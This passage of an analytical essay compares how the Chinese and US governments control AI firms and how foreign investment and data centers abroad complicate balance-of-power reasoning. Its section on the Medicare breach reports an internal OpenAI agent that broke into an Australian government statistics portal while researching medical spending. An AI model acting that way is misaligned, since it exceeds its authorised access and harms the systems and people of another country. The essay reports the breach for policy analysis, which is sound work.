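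A golden share gives the state a formal role in a private company. In April 2021 three state bodies, one of them a fund connected to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, paid 2 million yuan (about $300,000) for 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. Under the terms described in the Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023), the state bodies could name one of the subsidiary's three directors. They chose Wu Shugang, a party official who had run the regulator's division for online commentary. The other two directors can outvote Wu on some business questions, but the company cannot appoint or dismiss its chief censor without Wu's approval. BNN Bloomberg (2021) called it highly unusual for the government to put a director on a private technology firm's board, though the regulator's fund had bought stakes in many other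 such firms, including the AI company SenseTime.

Yang and Goh (2021) reported that the stake is not in ByteDance's parent company or in TikTok. In January 2023 the regulator's fund took 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary, mainly to control what a video service and a web browser showed. Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* says that this part of Alibaba brought in about 4 percent of the group's revenue. Both purchases concerned content, and nothing published suggests that they gave the state special rights over how either company trains AI models.

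State money reaches AI development more directly in China than in the United States. DeepSeek took its first outside investment in June 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), about 20 billion of it from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, outside investors had to join a partnership that Liang manages, where they have no votes and cannot sell for five years. The state's national AI fund was the only one that invested directly and kept its votes, though Liang can probably still win any vote. A later round may have changed these terms. Sacra, an investment research firm, cites a report that DeepSeek raised another $15.9 billion in October.

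Fortune (2026) found that state-backed investors lead some of China's biggest AI funding rounds and private investors join them, so DeepSeek is not a special case. The state-backed investors usually bring access to state-aligned customers as well as capital, according to The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*.

### Registration and security reviews

Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The rules also require the chatbot's answers to uphold "core socialist values". ByteDance and Zhipu were among the first companies approved, at the end of that month, and Alibaba followed in September. China had general rules on releases almost three years before the US government stopped a release with a letter to a single company. But the Chinese rules do not cover models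 that a company uses only internally, the same gap that Helen Toner found in the American system.

The state can also investigate how a company handles data. In September 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, of sending their users' questions to Claude. The Cyberspace Administration then began investigating both companies, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that officials visited the companies' offices and questioned executives and staff. The officials feared that data from the Chinese army, police and businesses had reached an American company.

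The regulator apparently learned of the problem from Anthropic's report, much as the US government had learned of the flaw in Fable from Amazon. China's many controls had not shown officials where two of the country's best-known AI companies were sending their users' data.

### Computing power and government customers

State-owned companies are building large computing centers, and the current five-year plan provides for a national system to monitor and distribute their capacity. Officials could use this system to reward a cooperative developer or slow down an uncooperative one, but there is no clear public case of this happening to a leading AI firm. Officials have influenced which chips companies buy. In September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. DeepSeek's V4 model,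 released the following April, runs on chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

The US government can reduce the same companies' computing power by limiting their access to advanced chips. In November 2026, Chinese technology firms were facing tighter American limits, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Each new limit makes these firms more dependent on chips and computing centers that Beijing can allocate.

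Government purchases also give officials some influence over AI companies, though less over a company that gives its models away. In February 2025 the Longgang district of Shenzhen installed DeepSeek's R1 model on its government network. It did not need a contract with DeepSeek, because anyone can download R1. Government purchases matter more to Zhipu, which sells customized systems to government bodies and state-owned companies.

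### Limits on travel and foreign sales

The newest controls limit who can leave the country. Early in 2026 officials began restricting foreign travel by DeepSeek's staff. By May top AI staff at Alibaba and other private companies also needed approval to go abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Companies were asking some researchers to hand over their passports (The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*). Regulations that took effect on September 15 allow exit bans on people who endanger China's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

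Later that month Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) summarizes the story, including its warning that ambitious researchers may now have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. The rule is meant to keep experts in the country, but it could lead some young researchers to leave.

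Officials also want a say in foreign sales. In June and early July 2026, the Ministry of Commerce discussed limiting foreign access to China's best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The limits might have covered open models and unreleased models.

The draft rules of October 16 were milder than those talks suggested. They would add 23 AI technologies to China's export control list and ban the export of some of them. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the banned group includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. Technology already released as open source would be exempt. By October 22, the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly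 and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

The draft would not restrict foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app. The US order against Anthropic, by contrast, cut off an online service. Beijing apparently worries more about losing the technology, while Washington worried in June about what foreigners could do with it.

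### Alibaba and Ant Group

On October 24, 2020, Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were stifling innovation. Ma also controlled Ant Group, which ran the payment app Alipay and was about to sell more than $34 billion of shares in what would have been the largest stock market listing ever. Regulators summoned Ma on November 2. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, two days before trading was due to start.

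In December 2020 regulators opened a monopoly investigation into Alibaba. It ended in April 2021 with a fine of 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), which Alibaba publicly accepted. Two days after the fine, regulators announced that Ant would become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, and his share of the votes fell from more than 50 percent to about 6 percent.

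Regulators had a real financial concern. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only about 2 percent of them on its own books, so banks would have suffered most of the losses if borrowers stopped paying. But Ant's loans were no riskier on November 3 than on October 21, when the securities regulator had approved the listing. The speech, given between those dates, better explains the timing. BNN Bloomberg reported that the government feared Ma and other entrepreneurs would eventually weaken the party's influence.

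The government broke Ma's power without taking ownership of either company. But its wider campaign against technology firms frightened foreign investors. When the economy weakened, officials moved from imposing large fines to taking small stakes, such as the one in Alibaba's video business. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with business leaders that DeepSeek's Liang also attended.

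What happened to Ma in 2020 may be one reason that no leading Chinese AI developer has publicly defied the government. It also makes the firms' real views hard to judge, since executives who remember it would probably settle a disagreement in private.

### The dispute over military–civil fusion

Military–civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into the development of military technology. Many American officials take it to mean that any Chinese company is, or could quickly become, an arm of the state. A 2017 law supports their view by requiring organizations to assist with intelligence work. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, which it accused of advancing China's military modernization. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and the search company Baidu to its list of Chinese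 military companies, according to Asia Times.

The Cairo Review article accepts that the state could demand military work from Chinese AI laboratories but finds no evidence that they have been deeply involved in it. It predicts that Beijing will want their cooperation while leaving them enough commercial freedom to keep innovating.

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) tested part of this dispute in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, using 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned firms or research institutions. But state-owned firms won larger contracts, worth about $747,000 on average compared with $170,000 for these companies. The most successful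 private supplier, the speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, while the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group won 90.

Private companies do work for the Chinese military, but the study offers little evidence that the leading AI developers do. The private suppliers it profiles mostly make drones, simulation software and systems for analyzing satellite images or speech. It does not profile DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance or Zhipu. Only five of the 338 organizations were headquartered in Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based.

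The study cannot rule out their involvement either, because it leaves out classified contracts and its data end just before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. That June, an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek's name appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the Chinese military and related organizations. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, later examined hundreds of tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and found that private companies had won most of the contracts to install its models.

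These records show that the military wants to use DeepSeek's models, but not that DeepSeek helped. The army can download a model and hire another company to install it, and Chinese military researchers had already downloaded and installed Meta's Llama themselves. A developer that releases its models openly cannot prevent this kind of use. *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, published by The Decoder, describes a later analysis of the army's requests, which covered drone swarms, deepfakes, cyber defense and ship tracking. These requests do not show who will supply the technology.

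The public record shows closer ties between leading AI developers and national security agencies in the United States than in China, the reverse of what many Americans would expect. The Chinese military contracts with a stated price in McFaul and colleagues' study total $535.5 million over two years, across all suppliers. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four American developers had a combined ceiling of $800 million, although the companies may receive far less. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. Chinese secrecy must account for some of this difference, but no one outside the Chinese government can say how much.

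### The two countries compared

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Mostly private, with some state funds and golden shares | Private, with no government stake in a frontier developer |
| Access to models | Many models are open to download; draft rules would limit some transfers abroad | The best models are closed; the government can get early access |
| Release authority | Registration required for public services since 2023 | No licensing law, but the government stopped one release and limited another in 2026 |
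| Refusal of military work | No known public refusal | Anthropic refused two uses and lost Pentagon business |
| Courts | No known lawsuit by a leading developer against the government | Anthropic won in one court and lost in another |
| Movement of staff | Many senior researchers need permission to go abroad | No general limit, though one order barred foreign employees from two models |

AI companies in China and the United States differ less in who owns them than in what they can do when they disagree with the government. Alibaba and DeepSeek are private companies, and the Chinese state's formal stakes in them are small or limited in purpose. In the United States, Anthropic could fight the Pentagon in public and in court. A Chinese company can in principle sue a government agency, but the courts answer to the Communist Party, which also directs the agency.

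Chinese companies have had more success against the American government. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi persuaded a federal judge in Washington to suspend a Pentagon decision that labeled it a Chinese military company, and the Pentagon then dropped the label.

Researchers' freedom to leave also matters, as the revolt by OpenAI's staff in 2023 showed. Chinese researchers can still change employers at home, but without a passport they cannot join a foreign competitor. The travel rules therefore also weaken the companies, because an owner in a dispute with the state can no longer credibly threaten to move the research team abroad.

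In an arm's-length relationship, government and companies deal with each other through contracts, regulation and courts, and neither directs the other from within. Much of the American relationship still fits this description even after 2026. No official sits on a frontier developer's board, and the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic went to court. But decisions about releasing the most capable models no longer fit it, because OpenAI yielded to the government over GPT-5.6 without a legal order and the rules that followed are secret.

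China was more open than the United States in one narrow respect, since it published its draft export list and invited comments until November 15. But the Chinese state still does not deal with companies at arm's length. The travel limits began informally, and a developer that dislikes the final export list will have little chance of overturning it.

The Cairo Review predicts that the two systems will fail in opposite ways. China may gradually control its companies so tightly that they lose talented people and stop experimenting. The United States may leave its companies alone until a crisis and then intervene hastily on weak legal grounds, which is roughly what critics say it did in June.

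### How each government reads the other

Each government tends to see its own controls as precautions and the other's as preparation for conflict. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will put national security ahead of a company's values. The engineers at the National Security Agency strengthened this impression. Many American analysts think China's AI laboratories are already effectively nationalized.

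Neither view accounts for real conflicts between the state and its firms. Chinese analysts who see Anthropic as part of the American state have to explain why it sued the Pentagon. The American view faced a similar test in September 2026. On September 8, US law enforcement and intelligence agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models on a large scale by training their own models on the answers. The agencies said the Chinese government might have known, and China's foreign ministry rejected the accusation as groundless. Two weeks later, China's internet regulator was reported to be investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot.

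The investigation suggests that the regulator did not know everything the companies were doing, which makes it hard to see them as simply arms of the state. It is weaker evidence that officials were unaware of the copying, since they may have known about it and not minded. They were worried about Chinese data reaching Anthropic, and *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) notes that Alibaba's larger copying campaign was not their focus.

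Mistaking a rival country's private companies for arms of its state can be self-fulfilling. The Straits Times reports that Chinese officials feared Washington would use Anthropic's Mythos model against China, and that the founder of the security company 360 said China needed its own Mythos. The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing would consider harsher control if the United States reached a dangerous level of AI capability while China still depended on private companies with different interests, though it would tighten licensing and issue direct instructions before any seizure. American officials would probably take those steps as confirmation that the companies had always belonged to the state.

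## Foreign investors, data centers abroad and harm across borders

American and Chinese officials tend to treat AI developers as national assets, but much of what the developers depend on is abroad. Foreign governments own shares in them and host some of their computers. The developers' systems can also do harm in other countries, as an OpenAI agent did when it broke into an Australian government website in June 2026.

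### Foreign shareholders

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, has one of the largest foreign stakes in a frontier developer. It paid OpenAI $10 billion on each of April 1, July 1 and October 1, 2026, which brought its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13 percent, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). SoftBank cannot remove OpenAI's directors, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints them all, but it has some influence because it provides money and builds data centers that OpenAI expects to use. SoftBank also depends on OpenAI. *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* (Singh, 2026) reports that SoftBank values its holding at $99.6 billion and has taken out a $10 billion loan with safeguards tied to the shares.

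Gulf governments invest in AI companies through state funds. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024 and helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026. The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025, and both funds have invested in xAI. These sums are totals from all investors, and the companies did not announce how much each fund paid.

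Small investors in such rounds usually get financial protections and sometimes information, but rarely a seat on the board. The Gulf funds have more influence over a company that hopes they will invest again. In a July 2025 memo to staff, which Wired published, Dario Amodei defended taking Gulf money but acknowledged that the hope of further investment could give the investors soft power over Anthropic.

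Anthropic now needs foreign investors' money less urgently. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, though it has also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. OpenAI was still looking for money in November 2026, when Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a round of $20 billion to $30 billion. It had just signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). Abu Dhabi could therefore invest in OpenAI, buy its services and host its computers at the same time.

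### How the United States reviews foreign stakes

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, can review any deal that would give a foreign investor control of an American business. An investor has control if it has the power to decide important matters for the business, even if it never uses that power.

A 2018 law also lets the committee review smaller stakes in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investor must get a board seat, an observer on the board, private technical information or a say in decisions about the technology. The committee usually cannot review a passive stake, which carries none of these rights, even if it is fairly large. The president can block a deal that threatens national security or make the investor sell.

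Investors usually have to notify the committee before investing in a company that makes critical technology if the company would need US permission to export that technology to them. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that a new export rule may exempt the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) from this requirement for some technologies, but apparently does not exempt Emirati companies.

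The committee looks mainly at the rights an investor receives, so it can easily miss the kind of influence Amodei described. Britain was more suspicious in 1988, when it made Kuwait reduce its stake in BP despite Kuwait's promise not to seek control.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The builder is G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI. Its first 200 megawatts were due to start running in 2026. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centers in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

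The export license determines who may receive the chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The department did not specify those requirements, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged it to do so.

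In July 2026 the department stopped requiring case-by-case licenses to send advanced AI chips to the UAE if the recipient and every end user are on an approved list (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Other shipments of these chips to the UAE still need a license. The list includes UAE government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, among them OpenAI and Oracle but not Anthropic. The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless the department renews it or the two "become U.S. companies", a phrase the rule does not define.

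Critics worry that G42 could serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official said the new system leaves no room for debate within the administration (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that Tahnoun had bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

Several parties could switch off Stargate UAE. The UAE could cut the power. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data center, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), so they could presumably stop the service. The US government could try to order them to do so, much as it made Anthropic withdraw Fable. It could also stop shipments of new chips and spare parts, but this would work slowly because the installed chips would keep running.

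The UAE is also the only state that could easily seize the site. It would get the chips and perhaps a copy of any model running there, because a data center has to hold a model's weights to answer users' requests. Encryption or quick deletion might prevent the copying. But the UAE would lose its supply of American chips and damage an alliance it relies on for defense. The seized chips would also be out of date within a few years, whereas the oil fields Iran nationalized in 1951 could produce for decades.

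In 2026 a greater danger came from a third country, Iran. After the United States and Israel attacked it in February, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, damaging two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. It included a map of the site, which is near an air base that hosts US troops. The UAE now plans to spread the project's later phases across the country, add air defenses and perhaps put some facilities underground or inside mountains. It thus has to defend a private American company's computers in a war between other states.

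Inspection depends on the UAE's cooperation. The US Commerce Department keeps an export control officer there, and the two governments agreed to check the campus's customers together. G42 has promised to screen staff, log activity and track the chips' location, according to btw.media's *G42 and the Proof Burden of Sovereign AI Workloads*. Researchers who toured one of G42's data centers were told that security matched normal American commercial standards and saw nothing to contradict this, but they doubted that such standards would stop state-backed attackers (CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*).

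### Anthropic's ownership rule and the Manus review

Companies and governments also use ownership to decide whom to exclude. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to any company that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries it does not serve, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates. Anthropic argued that such customers could be forced to share data with the Chinese state. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

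US chip controls also apply to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but no law required Anthropic to apply the same restriction to its own customers. Anthropic's rule is easy to evade if the company is right that DeepSeek and Moonshot later sent their users' questions to Claude.

China used its power over foreign investment to undo Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In 2025 the company raised $75 million from American-led investors, then closed those offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta bought Manus that December for more than $2 billion.

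Chinese officials began investigating Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus almost at once. Meta said that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026)). In the spring of 2026, China's main economic planning agency cited national security and ordered the companies to undo the deal. By June Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). In August Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had created since the purchase. The founders were back in charge by September, but the company's future ownership was unsettled, and Tencent was reportedly discussing becoming its largest shareholder (China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal*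 (2026)).

Meta, an American company, had bought Manus, whose legal home was Singapore, but China still treated Manus's technology and founders as its own. Meta complied with China's demands, probably in part because Chinese advertisers brought in about a tenth of its revenue. Other Chinese founders now have less reason to think they can escape Beijing's control by moving abroad.

### The Medicare breach

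Early on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get private data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public files.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It waited another 29 days before emailing a public inbox for security tips, at 2:42 a.m. on September 10. Most of the delay was OpenAI's, but the Australian government added to it. Staff first noticed the message almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it until nine days after the email.

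OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and raised it with Sam Altman. Three other government systems may also have been compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*).

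### When a state answers for a company

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts often follow, a state is not normally responsible for what a private company does. The main exceptions are when the company exercises governmental powers under the state's law, when it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and when the state later adopts the company's act as its own. The East India Company would have fallen under the first exception. If the White House did order SpaceX to slow down Ukraine's drones, the second would apply, though Ukraine would still have to show that the United States owed it the service.

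Control is hard to prove. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that arming, training and paying rebels in Nicaragua did not make the United States responsible for their abuses. To be responsible, the United States would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. Nothing suggests that any American official told OpenAI's agent to break into an Australian website, so the breach was almost certainly not an act of the United States.

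A state can also be responsible for failing to prevent activity on its territory from harming another state. Fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged farms and forests in Washington State in the 1920s and 1930s. An arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible, and Canada paid about $428,000 in all. But the two governments had agreed to arbitrate, and the tribunal limited the principle to serious harm established by clear and convincing evidence.

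The Medicare breach apparently did little damage. States also disagree about whether a similar duty applies to computer networks. Australia has said that states have some responsibility to stop harmful activity on their territory, while Britain and New Zealand have doubted that existing law imposes a general duty. A state would usually have to know about the danger, and there is no public evidence that the US government knew in June. It would be harder for the government to plead ignorance after a second breach, particularly if officials had tested and approved the model. As the government gains control over AI releases, other countries can more reasonably expect it to prevent the harm those releases cause.

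### What Australia could do

Australia could protest to Washington or reduce its cooperation. Countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts, would be lawful only if the United States had broken international law first. Acting against OpenAI itself is more promising.

Australian law makes unauthorized access to restricted data a crime, and can apply when the computer is in Australia and the offender is abroad. But prosecutors would have to prove fault by a person or the company, and OpenAI had asked the agent only to research medical spending. Privacy law is of little use if no personal information was involved. A lawsuit could seek the cost of investigating the breach and securing the portal, but that would be a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Australia also has a sanctions law for serious cyberattacks, which it first used in 2024 against a Russian accused of hacking a health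 insurer. Using it against a major American company over a breach that did so little damage would be legally doubtful and would harm relations with the United States.

New rules would probably achieve more. The Australian government has set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans AI safety legislation in 2027. It could require any developer that sells in Australia to report breaches within days, and make compliance a condition of government contracts. OpenAI has a reason to comply because it has customers in Australia and announced plans in December 2025 for a large data center in Sydney with the local company NextDC. A country with a smaller market and no OpenAI data center would have to rely more on the US government.

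## What the cases change in balance-of-power reasoning

Ownership was a poor guide to control in these cases. In 1973 Britain owned nearly half of BP but could not make it favor British customers. During the South African War, Britain had censored telegrams carried by cable companies in which it owned no shares. The table compares the ten cases on who owned the technology, who could direct its use, and how fast a state could take control.

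| Case | Owner | Who could direct use | Speed of state control |
|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Private shareholders | Directors on paper, governors in India in practice | 8 years from the Bengal tax grant to the first regulation, 19 to supervision by ministers |
| Submarine telegraphs | Private investors, mostly British | The companies in peacetime, British ministers and censors in war | As soon as a minister signed a warrant |
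| Arms makers | Private shareholders | Firms chose the buyers, who then directed use | Days, for two battleships in 1914 |
| Anglo-Persian Oil, later BP | The British state and private investors | Managers, subject to a government veto | Immediate on paper, but no priority for Britain in 1973 |
| Starlink in Ukraine | SpaceX, which Musk controls | Musk in 2022, probably the White House in October 2026 | Untested in 2022, unknown for the reported order of 2026 |
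| AI defense suppliers, 2024–2025 | Private and listed companies | Agencies, within limits the developers set | Not attempted |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Anthropic's investors, with most votes held by its founders | The Pentagon, within two limits | A week to order Claude's removal, no change to the limits by December |
| Model releases in June 2026 | Anthropic's and OpenAI's investors | The developers, then partly the US government | 90 minutes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
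| Chinese technology firms | Mostly private, with some state stakes | Managers, within official limits | 10 days from Jack Ma's speech to the halt of Ant's listing, over 2 years until he gave up control |
| AI assets abroad | American and foreign investors | Operators, host states and the US government | Months for China to undo Meta's purchase of Manus |

### Stopping a firm and making it work

Many of these cases fit the hypothesis that states can quickly stop or seize a firm's product but are slow to make the firm work on their terms. Churchill took the Ottoman battleships within days, and the Commerce Department took two AI models off the market in an afternoon. But the Pentagon never got Claude without its two limits, and Britain could not make the cable companies lay an unprofitable line across the Pacific, even though it could censor them.

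Some cases do not fit. London was slow to stop the East India Company's wars because orders took five months to arrive. British ministers made cable companies work on wartime terms almost at once, and Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 kept production going; the work itself hardly changed in either case.

A narrower hypothesis fits the cases better: states can quickly stop anything within their reach and keep routine work going, but they are slow to obtain work that needs new investment, rare skill or judgment. Running an existing AI model is fairly routine, but training a better one is not. A government that seized a developer against its staff's wishes might therefore get a very good model that competitors would overtake within months.

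Ten cases cannot establish such a rule. Several involve the same American companies within a three-year period. Conflicts also leave more records than quiet compliance does, so states may be better at getting firms to work for them than these cases suggest. States can also change suppliers, as the Pentagon did when it signed a contract with OpenAI the day after it announced Anthropic's exclusion.

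The balance of power depends partly on whether a state can use a company or only shut it down. A state that can shut a company down is safer from that company, but shutting it down doesn't strengthen the state against its rivals.

### Counting capability

Analysts who count models or chips by country assume that a government can use everything its companies have. They could instead multiply each firm's capability by the chance that its government can direct the firm in time. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

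| Firm | Capability | Chance that the state can direct it in time | Weighted capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, firm 1 | 50 | 0.9 | 45 |
| State A, firm 2 | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |
| State A, firm 3 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| **State A, total** | **100** | | **70** |
| State B, firm 1 | 60 | 0.95 | 57 |
| State B, firm 2 | 20 | 0.95 | 19 |
| **State B, total** | **80** | | **76** |

State A has more total capability, but State B can expect to use more. A would match B without adding any chips if it raised the chance of cooperation from its two less cooperative firms from 0.5 to 0.62, perhaps through clearer laws or better contracts. Harsher methods might reduce A's capability. If they raised the chance to 0.7 but drove away a fifth of those firms' capability, A's weighted total would rise only to 73.

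The result depends heavily on the deadline. In a war that lasted for years, both governments could probably direct all their firms eventually, and A's larger total would matter again. In an AI transition that lasted six weeks, both might be much less likely to direct their firms in time. The same company can therefore add a lot to its state's strength in a long conflict but little in a short one.

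Averages also don't show the risk that a state will fail to direct all of its firms. If A's three firms decide independently, A has only a 22.5 percent chance of directing them all, whereas B has a 90 percent chance of directing both of its own. A's generals cannot safely plan to use all 100 units, but B's generals might prepare to face them all. Each side could then build up more than the averages would justify.

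Segal counts the stable relationship between the state and firms among China's advantages in AI. In this scheme, that means a high and predictable chance that the state can direct the firms. But a Chinese official might hesitate to put that chance at 0.95, since regulators apparently learned from Anthropic where DeepSeek was sending its users' data.

The scheme leaves out openly released models, which add to the strength of any state that can run them. It also treats capabilities as additive, but three similar models may be little better than one for finding flaws in an enemy's network. For that task, it may make more sense to compare the best model each state can direct.

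### Whose aims count

Walt's version of the theory requires states to judge each other's intentions. When a company owns the technology, states also have to decide whose intentions to judge. Ukraine had to judge Musk's intentions in 2022, and probably the White House's by October 2026.

Until the home state can take control, the aims of the company's managers matter most. A great power can often concentrate on the other great power, but weaker states may have to worry about the company itself. Segal warns that the company could cut off their access to data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

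Private decisions can also look like government policy. No law required Anthropic to stop selling to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but an official in Beijing could easily take the decision as part of an American plan. Governments, in turn, sometimes benefit when matters they control look private. In 1914 Britain told Russia that it could not interfere in private shipbuilding contracts, then took the ships when it wanted them.

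Companies publish their aims, which helps only a little. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company views AI development in "commercial, national, and human" terms, that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. In a post introducing its work on AI futures, OpenAI calls for a balance of power in which no single actor or small group can dominate the rest. But OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals and argues that the United States should lead on international standards.

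A foreign government might believe all of this and still be worried. An automated researcher could start the rapid transition that Bostrom described. Control of the company may also change hands, or its home state may take over. Britain, similarly, did not rely on Kuwait's promises about BP.

### Deterring a firm

Balance-of-power reasoning also relies on deterrence, in which one state threatens another to keep it from acting. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) applied this to AI under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They expect a great power to sabotage a rival's AI project before it can produce an overwhelming advantage, and they think the threat of sabotage could discourage states from seeking one. Sabotage could include cyberattacks on data centers and, according to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Delaney), physical strikes on computing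 and energy infrastructure.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes the targets as any AI projects that states see as imminent threats to their survival. A private data center could therefore be a target as easily as a government one. It is less clear whether the threat of being targeted would restrain the company that owns it.

The threat might work through the company's home state. China might warn Washington that it will sabotage a particular training run, and Washington might order the company to stop. Governments can stop things quickly, but Washington would have to know about the run, and several firms may be close to the same result. If Washington had a 90 percent chance of stopping each of three firms in time, and the chances were independent, it would have only about a 73 percent chance of stopping all three.

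The threat might also frighten the company itself, which could lose billions of dollars of equipment. However, its managers would not suffer most of the harm from a war between states, and they might expect their government to defend them or pay for the damage. A company racing a competitor also has reason to hope that someone else will be the target.

Iran's threat against Stargate UAE in April 2026 is the closest real example. The United Arab Emirates went ahead with the project and planned better protection for it. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because Iran made the threat during a war and was not demanding an end to AI development. It still suggests that owners and host states may protect a valuable data center rather than give it up.

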